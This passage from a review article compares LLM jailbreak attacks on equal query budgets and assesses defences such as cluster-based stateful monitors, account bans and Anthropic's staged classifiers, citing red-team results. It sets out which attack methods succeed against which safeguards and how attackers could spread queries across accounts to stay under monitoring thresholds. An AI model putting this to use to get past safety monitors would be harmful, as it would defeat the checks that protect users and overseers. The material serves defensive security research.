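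Like an ordinary monitor, the new one first uses a language model to give each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A second model then turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor compares this list with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar conversations from all users. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is near enough.

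Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations and drops duplicates. When their highest scores add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads several of them together and decides whether to refuse the current request. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review that none would trigger alone, and a single very suspicious request also triggers one.

If a provider had stored 10 million conversations in 50,000 clusters, comparing each new request with the cluster centres would take 50,000 comparisons instead of 10 million. The slower review by a language model affects few requests, so about 99% of the traffic in the tests had almost no extra delay.

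Brown and colleagues hid attacks in a much larger stream of ordinary coding and web conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cluster | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
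| 100 | Cluster | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The cluster monitor did better than the ordinary monitor in both settings, but it caught fewer attacks when there was more ordinary traffic around them. With looser thresholds, it caught 85.0% of attacks in the larger stream and refused 4.30% of ordinary conversations, while the ordinary monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. It also stopped attacks earlier, reducing the number of harmful steps before the first refusal from 37.2 to 25.4 on a measure of the slowest detections.

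Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, knowing fully how it worked. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed for. Testers reused variants of the same jailbreak, even after changing user names, and the variants fell into the same clusters. The more related activity there was in other sessions, the more often the monitor flagged a harmful request. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens, which fits the weak results of Pratap and colleagues' monitor.

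Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence from the monitor and complete part of a task. Sabolić and colleagues found that clustering queries stopped standard iterative jailbreak attacks but not adaptive ones.

### Queries from many accounts

An attacker with A accounts can send about A × k/f queries if the provider judges each account alone. At f = 0.9 and k = 5, a hundred accounts would allow about 560 queries. The provider can reduce this number by making accounts harder to open, by flagging a larger share of harmful queries, or by linking the accounts so that closing one affects the rest.

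Linking accounts also has limits. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies them for a different kind of misuse, in which someone collects a model's answers through many accounts to train a copy. The paper finds that monitoring catches careless campaigns, but no monitor can detect a campaign from its queries alone if they have the same statistical make-up as ordinary traffic. If they differ, the monitor can eventually detect the campaign, and how long that takes depends on the size of the difference.

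A jailbreak search probably can't blend in completely with ordinary traffic, because at some point it has to ask for something harmful, and ordinary users rarely do. But the attacker needs only one success before detection, so a monitor that needs a thousand queries to detect an attack is useless against one that succeeds in twenty. Stateful monitoring therefore works best against the attacks with the longest searches. It does little against a published template that works the first time or a prompt the attacker has perfected on a local model.

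The same paper found that honest customers can look coordinated. A company that tests a model from ten accounts sends similar queries at similar times, just as someone copying the model would. The monitor detects a coordinated change of topic but not the reason for it.

### What false alarms cost

Even a low rate of false alarms affects many people, because harmful queries are rare. One of Brown and colleagues' test streams had 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 ordinary ones. A refusal rate of 1.47% on the ordinary conversations would affect 400 of them. Even if the monitor had also flagged every harmful conversation, about 60% of the flagged conversations would have been innocent. In real traffic, the share of harmful conversations is presumably much smaller than 1%, so nearly all flagged conversations would be innocent.

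Wrongly refusing a query wastes a few minutes of a user's time, but wrongly closing an account can do much more harm. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary queries, and the provider closes an account after five flags. A programmer who sends 200 queries a day would lose the account after 25 days on average. If only flags from the past seven days counted, about 1.4% of such programmers would still have five or more in a given week. A small k therefore makes a search difficult for an attacker but also puts heavy users at risk of losing their accounts, unless the classifier makes very few mistakes or a person reviews the case first.

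Some of OpenAI's measures are milder for this reason. The company may hold back a reply while it runs another check, but OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says this does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Customers whose traffic exceeds OpenAI's thresholds can lose access temporarily, and they can contact support if they need it back within seven days. For developers who use safety identifiers, a person reviews the case and OpenAI sends warnings before it cuts off an individual user.

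Public figures don't show how often providers close accounts by mistake. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts and 52,000 appeals for the second half of 2025. About 3% of the appeals succeeded, which overturned 1,700 bans, or roughly one in 850. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher, since many people never appeal. The total also includes bans for other reasons, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, so it doesn't show how many of the accounts belonged to people attempting jailbreaks.

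The damage also depends on what else the account controls. In November 2026, Google wrongly suspended the account of a developer trying to use its AI product Antigravity. The company blamed its anti-hijacking systems and said the case was unrelated to AI use. But a suspension can lock the owner of a Google account out of email, photos and files, and Sharma reports that other developers began asking whether it was safe to use Gemini from their main account.

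## Attack methods compared on equal budgets

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two 2024 benchmarks, gave researchers shared requests and judges, but neither gave every attack the same number of tries. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. They fixed the requests, the judge and the maximum reply length, but kept the original code for most methods, so GCG spent about 20 minutes on one prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model, while human-written jailbreaks needed no search. The comparison also mixed white-box, black-box and transferred attacks. To save money, they replaced closed attacker models with the open-weight Mixtral, and they acknowledge that this can weaken the attack.

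Their main finding is that every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack. This doesn't depend on a ranking, so it holds despite these differences.

In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues reported the average number of queries and tokens beside most success rates, but they set no limit on either. On GPT-4, a random search over tokens succeeded on 78% of requests with about 1,000 queries per request, while PAIR succeeded on 34% with 51. These figures don't show whether PAIR would have closed the gap with twenty times as many queries. Readers also can't safely combine these results with HarmBench's, because JailbreakBench cut replies off at 150 tokens and HarmBench at 512.

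### Eleven attacks with 100 calls each

In August 2026, He and colleagues gave 11 attacks the same limit of 100 target calls per request. Three attacks used fixed templates, one was Best-of-N, and seven were driven by an attacker LLM, Qwen2.5-7B in every case. They tested the attacks with HarmBench's 200 standard requests on two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. Llama Guard 4 judged all the replies.

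| Attack | Type | Average success | Success on gpt-oss-120b | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | LLM-driven | 98.7% | 97.0% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | Fixed template | 90.7% | 83.5% | – |
| CipherChat (5 templates) | Fixed template | 88.5% | 76.5% | – |
| Best-of-N | Repeated sampling | 81.3% | 71.0% | 42.5 |
| TAP | LLM-driven | 70.3% | 22.5% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | LLM-driven | 65.9% | 0.0% | 48.8 |
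| AutoDAN-Turbo | LLM-driven | 61.7% | 16.0% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | LLM-driven | 60.8% | 30.5% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | LLM-driven | 43.7% | 15.5% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | LLM-driven | 27.7% | 11.0% | 80.4 |
| DeepInception (8 templates) | Fixed template | 24.1% | 0.0% | – |

The fixed-template attacks have no average because they run out of templates long before the hundredth call.

Complicated methods did not generally beat simple ones. Best-of-N makes no attacker calls, yet it had a higher average success rate than six of the seven LLM-driven attacks. The exception was ReNeLLM, which had a success rate of at least 97% on every target. CodeAttack also had a higher average success rate than Best-of-N, with at most eight target calls per request.

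Best-of-N's lead over TAP depends on which models are averaged. On the two Llama models, the attacks were within five percentage points of each other. TAP led by 30.5 points on GPT-4o, but Best-of-N led by 34 and 48.5 points on the two gpt-oss models. The gpt-oss models' uniform refusals may have hampered TAP, as they seem to have hampered AutoDAN-Turbo, but they don't affect Best-of-N. TAP would have had the higher average if two more models like GPT-4o had replaced the gpt-oss models.

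The counting rules also disadvantage some attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo's warm-up calls count toward its query budget here, so its score is closest to what an attacker with only a few requests would achieve.

### How the order changes with the budget

On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% at 5 calls and Best-of-N 43.5%. At 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. He and colleagues found the same reversal when they averaged over all five targets on JailbreakBench's 100 requests:

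| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

TAP and Best-of-N tied at 30 calls. PAIR's rank changed the most as the budget grew. Among the eight attacks that can use the whole budget, it ranked last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100.

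TAP reached half of its eventual successes by the fifth call. Its successes also came early against much newer models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the first refinement step produced 247 of TAP's 477 apparent successes against Fable 5.

### How firm the figures are

To see how much the curves depended on the choice of requests, He and colleagues redrew the requests at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the curves for two of the targets. The curves kept their general shapes, but the ranges for some attacks overlapped at particular budgets, so small gaps between attacks are not evidence of a ranking.

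This check reuses the stored replies, so it doesn't show how much results vary by chance between runs. Their second set of HarmBench runs, which used Mistral-7B as the attacker model, gives some idea of that variation. Best-of-N has no attacker model, so only chance should have changed its results. Its success rate fell from 92.0% to 85.5% on gpt-oss-20b but barely changed on Llama-3.1-8B, where it again finished slightly ahead of TAP.

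Some of the average call counts from the runs with Mistral are impossible under the paper's definition. GPTFuzzer, for example, has a success rate of 3% on gpt-oss-120b and an average of 61.4 target calls. If the other 97% of requests used the full 100 calls, the average would be at least 97. Perhaps some runs ended early and the researchers counted only the calls made. The averages in the main comparison do not have this problem.

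Rainbow Teaming's HarmBench result on gpt-oss-120b also looks doubtful. The attack succeeded on none of that benchmark's 200 requests but on 47% of JailbreakBench's, with the same attacker model and judge. If a fault in the run caused the zero, the attack's average of 65.9% is too low.

A larger reservation is that using one small attacker model probably understates what the LLM-driven attacks can do compared with Best-of-N and the templates, which don't need an attacker model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Using the same attacker model does make the LLM-driven attacks comparable with each other.

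### Target calls against attacker calls

ReNeLLM's 3.9 target calls per request leave out the rewriting it does first. He and colleagues used a Pareto comparison to include this work without adding attacker calls to target calls. They chose a success rate, found the smallest target-call budget at which each attack reached it, and recorded the average number of attacker calls at that budget. One attack dominates another if it needs no more calls of either kind and fewer of at least one. The attacks that no other dominates form the Pareto frontier.

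These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench:

| Attack | Target budget for 60% success | Attacker calls | Target budget for 90% success | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.2 | not reached | – |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.6 | not reached | – |

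At 60%, the first four attacks are on the frontier. AutoDAN-Turbo is not, because TAP needs fewer attacker and target calls. At 90%, only ReNeLLM and Rainbow Teaming remain. Rainbow Teaming needs about ten fewer attacker calls per request than ReNeLLM, but its target budget is 82 instead of 4.

No LLM-driven attack had the lowest count in both columns, because screening prompts before sending them reduces target calls but adds attacker calls. ReNeLLM screens its rewrites first, while PAIR sends every draft to the target.

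The difference is smaller than it appears in the table, because the table gives the maximum number of target calls but the average number of attacker calls. PAIR makes one attacker call for each target call, so it must also have averaged about 7 target calls, not 13.

The trade-off almost disappeared in a second test, on Llama-3.1-70B with HarmBench requests and Mistral-7B as the attacker model. To reach a 60% success rate, ReNeLLM needed 1 target call and 3.83 attacker calls, while PAIR needed a budget of 7 target calls and 3.79 attacker calls. PAIR stayed on the frontier only because it used 0.04 fewer attacker calls. ReNeLLM's attacker calls fell from 17.5 in the first test to 3.8 in the second. This drop must come from the attacker model, the requests or the way the attack ran, because ReNeLLM makes these calls before the target replies, so the change of target can't have affected them.

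The frontier also excludes attacks that make no attacker calls. CodeAttack's eight templates jailbroke Llama-3.1-8B on 95% of the same JailbreakBench requests. If included, CodeAttack would dominate Rainbow Teaming at the 90% level, and only CodeAttack and ReNeLLM would be on the frontier.

### Twenty calls against newer models

He and colleagues then cut the budget to 20 target calls and tested four of the attacks, plus their own composite attack, ReCode, on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used JailbreakBench's 100 requests and kept Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker model. GPT-4o replaced Llama Guard 4 as the judge, and only its top score counted as success.

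| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average success | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% | 70.3% | 9.7 |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% | 35.3% | 23.7 |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% | 35.0% | 46.7 |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% | 18.3% | 0 |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% | 7.0% | 0 |

The simple attacks lost most of their advantage. CodeAttack's far lower success rates on the three closed models are probably due mostly to the models and their safeguards rather than the stricter judge. He and colleagues also ran this test on the two gpt-oss models, where switching to the stricter judge lowered CodeAttack's success rate only from 89% to 86% on one and from 82% to 76% on the other. For Best-of-N, the smaller budget also matters because the attack relies on many attempts.

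ReNeLLM and TAP have almost the same average, but their results differed by at least 19 points on each of the three models. TAP drew replies that were more useful to an attacker, with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.427 compared with 0.329 for ReNeLLM.

ReCode had the highest success rate on all three models and made fewer attacker calls than ReNeLLM or TAP. Its average success rate was 19.0% with one target call, 46.0% with five and 59.7% with ten. An LLM-driven attack can therefore be efficient in both attacker and target calls, without the trade-off seen among the earlier attacks. However, He and colleagues designed ReCode after comparing the other attacks on the same 100 requests, which may have given it an advantage.

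ReCode was also conspicuous on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where a content filter blocked 40.4% of its calls. If each block counted as a flag and the provider closed accounts after five flags, an account would last about 12 calls. ReCode averaged more than 14 calls per request on this model, so the attacker would typically lose at least one account for each request. A version with one component removed was blocked on only 15.1% of calls and succeeded on 57% of requests, more often than the full version. ReCode had a slightly higher success rate than TAP on this model, but the replies it obtained were less useful, scoring 0.463 on StrongREJECT against TAP's 0.584.

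### A wider comparison without equal budgets

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of the field for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, compares attacks on more dimensions but doesn't equalise their budgets. It covers 13 attacks on ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with requests from HarmBench. On Llama-3-8B, the attacks used between 889 and 444,005 tokens per request, a roughly 500-fold range.

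Seven of the attacks also appear in the comparison at 100 calls:

| Attack | Success, He and colleagues | Success, Xu and colleagues | Tokens per request | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 66.6% | 5,682 | 0.44 |
| CodeAttack | 90.7% | 54.6% | 889 | 0.06 |
| CipherChat | 88.5% | 27.4% | 3,890 | 0.27 |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 18.1% | 28,781 | 0.16 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61.7% | 40.2% | 57,205 | 0.12 |
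| PAIR | 60.8% | 50.2% | 74,162 | 0.31 |
| GPTFuzzer | 43.7% | 52.2% | 15,959 | 0.24 |

Both studies rank ReNeLLM first and CodeAttack second, which is good evidence for those two positions. They disagree most about Best-of-N, which ranks last of the seven attacks in Xu and colleagues' results. The ten targets in that study include several that strongly resist Best-of-N, such as o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the gap between the studies is just as large on small Llama models, where Best-of-N reached 11% on Llama-3-8B in one study and 96% on Llama-3.1-8B in the other.

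Budget alone is unlikely to explain the 85-point gap between the two Best-of-N results. At a few hundred tokens for each prompt and reply, 28,781 tokens would cover dozens of calls, and He and colleagues had already measured 43.5% at five. The judge probably explains some of the gap. When Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels, the success rate from an earlier Llama Guard was off by 8.3 percentage points, while the rate from a judge made of several cooperating models was off by only 0.3. But an error of 8.3 points is far too small to account for the whole gap. The two versions of Best-of-N may also have differed in how they varied the request or when they stopped.

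The instability column shows how much an attack's results varied when Xu and colleagues ran it repeatedly. They chose 12 questions, generated ten prompts for each and took the standard deviation of the outcomes. For outcomes that are either success or failure, this equals

√(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of the ten prompts that worked. It is highest, at 0.5, when half of them work, and it is zero when all of them work or none do. A low value can therefore mean that an attack reliably succeeds or that it reliably fails. Best-of-N's 0.16 probably owes a lot to questions on which it never succeeded.

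ReNeLLM's 0.44 is consistent with its results on equal budgets. A single prompt often failed (its success rate at one call was 40%), but a few more were usually enough. An attack that is unstable in this sense can still be the most effective one with a budget of five calls.

Xu and colleagues conclude that no attack combined high success, transfer to other models, low cost and stability. CodeAttack had a low cost and was stable, but its prompts for one model worked on others only 18% of the time. ReNeLLM's prompts transferred 32% of the time but were unstable. ActorBreaker, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns, came second overall with a 61.4% success rate and succeeded on 53% of requests to o1-mini. The equal-budget comparison by He and colleagues covered only single-turn attacks, so ActorBreaker's rank on an equal budget is unknown.

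### Curves that level off

Wang and colleagues, whose scaling study appeared in March 2026, equalised computation instead of calls. They compared four kinds of attack: optimisation, prompts that an attacker model refines, selection from many samples, and genetic search, which breeds new prompts from the best earlier ones. For each attack they fitted a saturating exponential to the success score as computation increased. In its simplest form, such a curve is

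S(C) = S_max (1 − e^(−C/τ)).

C is the computation used, S_max is the ceiling on the score, and τ sets how quickly the score approaches that ceiling. The score reaches 63% of the ceiling when C equals τ, and 95% when C is three times τ. The two parameters separate an attack's ceiling from its speed, which a comparison at one budget mixes together. An attack with a small τ and a low ceiling is best for an attacker with little computation, but one with a larger τ and a higher ceiling does better once enough computation is used.

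The curve summarises the measured range well only if the attack levels off, and Best-of-N may not. In the JailbreakBench averages above, it reached 38.4% at 10 calls and 59.6% at 30. A saturating exponential through those two points levels off at about 64%, but the measured rate at 100 calls was 78.6%. The formula of Hughes and colleagues, fitted to the same two points, gives 77% at 100 calls. A provider that treated the ceiling of a fitted curve as the most an attacker could achieve might badly underestimate repeated sampling.

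Wang and colleagues also plotted the attacks' success against their stealth, and the prompting methods scored high on both. This result is consistent with PAIR's success against perplexity filters, but the plot doesn't account for the trail of queries an attack leaves. PAIR averaged 47.8 target calls per request in the 100-call comparison.

Success rates also depended on the type of request, and were typically higher for requests for misinformation than for other harmful requests. Two studies with equal budgets can therefore report different success rates if one has more misinformation requests in its test set.

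### Why one study ranked token search first

Wang and colleagues found prompting more efficient than optimisation, but in Boreiko and colleagues' N-gram study a random search over tokens beat PAIR by 89% to 13%. Other studies ran the same two attacks, and their results help to explain the disagreement:

| Study | Target model | PAIR | Token search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 69% | 89% |
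| Boreiko and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 19% | 98% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 37% | 97% |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 2% | 95% |
| Chao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 34% | 78% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.5% | 0% |

Token search did well on both open models in each study, while PAIR's success rate on the same model varied widely between studies. One likely reason is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider places before the user's message. Boreiko and colleagues gave every target the system prompt written for Llama 2, which tells the model to avoid harmful answers. Token search can adjust its text to the target with those instructions in place and measure its progress after each change, while PAIR gets much less information from each refusal.

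Boreiko et al. also kept each method's own stopping rule where they could, so some attacks used less computation than the budget allowed. The judges and requests differed between studies too. He et al. reported a success rate of 79.5% for PAIR on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 100 target calls, while Boreiko et al. reported 4%. The published figures don't show how much of that gap comes from the judge, the system prompt, the attacker model or the number of calls.

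Token search led in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison because it could use the targets' output probabilities, which were not available to the text-only attackers in He and colleagues' comparison. Boreiko and colleagues allowed white-box access because they wanted to know how safe each model was in an unfavourable case, and all ten of their targets were open-weight models with at most 13 billion parameters.

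The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that much depends on this access. Token search succeeded on at least 91% of requests to six of their ten models and on at most 5% to the other four. They measured the unevenness with a concentration index, which divides each model's success rate by the total for all models and adds up the squares of these shares. The index is 0.10 if success is equal on all ten models and 1 if it is confined to one. Token search scored 0.16, which is what an attack would score if it worked equally well on about six models and failed on the rest.

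Xu and colleagues attribute the four failures to better safety training in recent models. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B is as recent as three of the four and token search succeeded against it 95% of the time. Qwen3-235B has open weights, while the four resistant models are all closed, so the attack may have failed on them partly because it couldn't get the probabilities it needs. A company that releases a model's weights should therefore treat token search as a serious threat, however it ranks among text-only attacks. For a company that returns only text, attacks that rewrite the request are more urgent to test, since ReNeLLM still succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% to o1-mini.

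## What changes against guarded frontier models

Many of the highest success rates in the previous section were measured on models with little protection beyond their refusal training. Companies usually deploy the most capable commercial models, known as frontier models, with several further safeguards. An attack has to get past all of these, but researchers often test with some of them switched off.

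### The layers of a deployed system

Refusal training is the innermost layer of defense, and the only one sure to remain when someone else runs an open-weight model. The company can also add a system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model gave a harmful reply to 5.3% of undisguised harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 0.5% on Anthropic's own chatbot site with a near-final version of the site's system prompt. However, the share of harmless requests on sensitive topics that it refused rose from zero to 0.34%. A jailbreak may overcome a system prompt more often than a plain request does.

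The next layer is classifiers that screen the user's input, the target's output or both, but only in domains the company has chosen. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as one underlying model, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable, which is open to everyone.

A safeguard can send a query to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, queries on some topics went to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The safeguards took effect in under 5% of sessions. This rerouting complicates measurement because a harmful reply in a Fable 5 session might have come from Opus 4.8.

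Anthropic also uses access controls and offline monitoring, which examines conversations after they happen. OpenAI has similar layers. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI also trained that model to refuse more when a user has been flagged as a possible high risk. An attacker who has been flagged may therefore face a stricter model than a researcher with a clean account.

A model can be much easier to jailbreak alone than inside the full system. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests, compared with 91.5% for the later GPT-6 Astra. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 variants in the FAR.AI tests. Its classifiers presumably stopped much of what its refusal training missed, though the two sets of tests used different attacks.

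### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to defend against universal jailbreaks. One classifier reads the prompt, and another scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list and retraining the classifiers.

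Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

That prototype refused far more than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version and tested it automatically on attacks held out of its training. The success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours apply to the prototype and the modest increases in refusals and computation to the later version, so neither result shows how the other system would have performed.

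Anthropic acknowledges that testers in a bounty programme later found one universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested their own implementation of the same design and recorded four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. The design was weak because each classifier checked only the input or only the output. Some attacks scattered a request through a harmless-looking input, and others got the model to disguise its reply so that it looked harmless without the question.

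These disguises also make the answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive unreliable information.

### Screening in stages

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the question. This took 50% more computing than the older design. To reduce the cost, they put a cheap classifier in front that checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share r of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

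c₁ + r × c₂.

In the original version, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the average compute per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The final version replaces the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the target model already computes as it writes. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. False alarms in the first stage use extra compute but don't inconvenience users, because that stage only passes exchanges on to the second.

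In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Red-team queries | Serious breaches | Breaches per million queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
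| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The gain in security is less certain because breaches were so rare. If the final system had been no better than the older design, testers would have expected 3.7 breaches in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of seeing one or none.

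How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But the drop is only about a third when measured from the older design in the table, which refused 0.073% of ordinary traffic.

No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. But experts outside the programme found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that its automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Human testers' failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that an automated search would also fail.

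### What expert hours measure

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious breach, which took 30 hours to find. The 30 hours exclude the time of testers who failed, so a figure nearer 1,736 hours per breach is better for planning a search, though a single breach is a poor basis for any estimate.

UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads its red team, gives figures that fit this: a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The team has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

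The protection is also uneven. Davies reports that it took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so Davies credits the companies' work on safeguards for the improvement.

The hours an expert spends on an attack aren't a measure of how many queries it needs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a case in which Davies's team used an algorithm to send a model thousands of questions and prompts. An attack that takes an expert a few hours can therefore leave many queries in the provider's records.

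### The Italian study of three Anthropic models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers a much broader range of harms than the weapons tests. Its 7,826 requests fall into ten categories, from fraud and cybercrime to medical advice and child safety. The attacker models had no safety training. An attack counted as a success only if it received four of the judge panel's five votes.

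| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (some topics only) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static encodings and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the most vulnerable to both attacks that Franco ran against all of them. A change in the attacker model could explain part of this. Franco used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but a newer one with 27 billion parameters against Fable 5.1. Franco argues against this explanation on the grounds that a stronger attacker should help all attacks about equally, whereas persuasion succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and TAP less than twice as often. This argument is weak, because He et al. found that changing the attacker model affected some methods far more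 than others.

Anthropic's own tests with undisguised requests, which need no attacker model, provide better support. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies to 5.3% of them and Fable 5 to 3.1%. Anthropic also describes a pattern that Franco noticed in the confirmed jailbreaks, in which the model declines the request but then supplies related operational detail. About a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, so a judge that read only the opening would have missed many of those.

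The three models also failed on different topics. With TAP and persuasion combined, the success rate on cybersecurity requests was 9.2% for Opus 4.8, 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1. But on requests about psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1's rate was 45.6%, the highest for any topic in the study. Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. One would expect this pattern if classifiers protected the Fable models on cybersecurity but not on other topics. The study can't confirm this explanation, because Franco writes that production safeguards were "not modelled" but also calls the tested configurations "hardened".

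Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. When only attempts that got a reply are counted, TAP's success rates become 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, while persuasion's stay far apart at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%.

Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against TAP came largely from declining to engage. That helps explain the result, but an empty reply protects the provider as well as a written refusal does. The requests Fable 5 answered may also have been the milder ones.

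The rates in the bottom row of the table use a different denominator. TAP's rates are shares of requests, because a whole TAP search on one request counts as one attempt. The static attacks tried six encodings and templates on each request, so each request counts as six attempts. If the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 all came from different requests, the static attacks succeeded on 1.0% of requests, compared with 0.17% of attempts. For Fable 5, the corresponding share of requests is 0.2%.

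Both figures are low, but Franco's claim that obfuscation alone is "no longer a viable attack" against frontier models is too strong. The study tested six known techniques on two models from one company. In tests by He and colleagues, CodeAttack's templates succeeded on 33% of requests to GPT-5.

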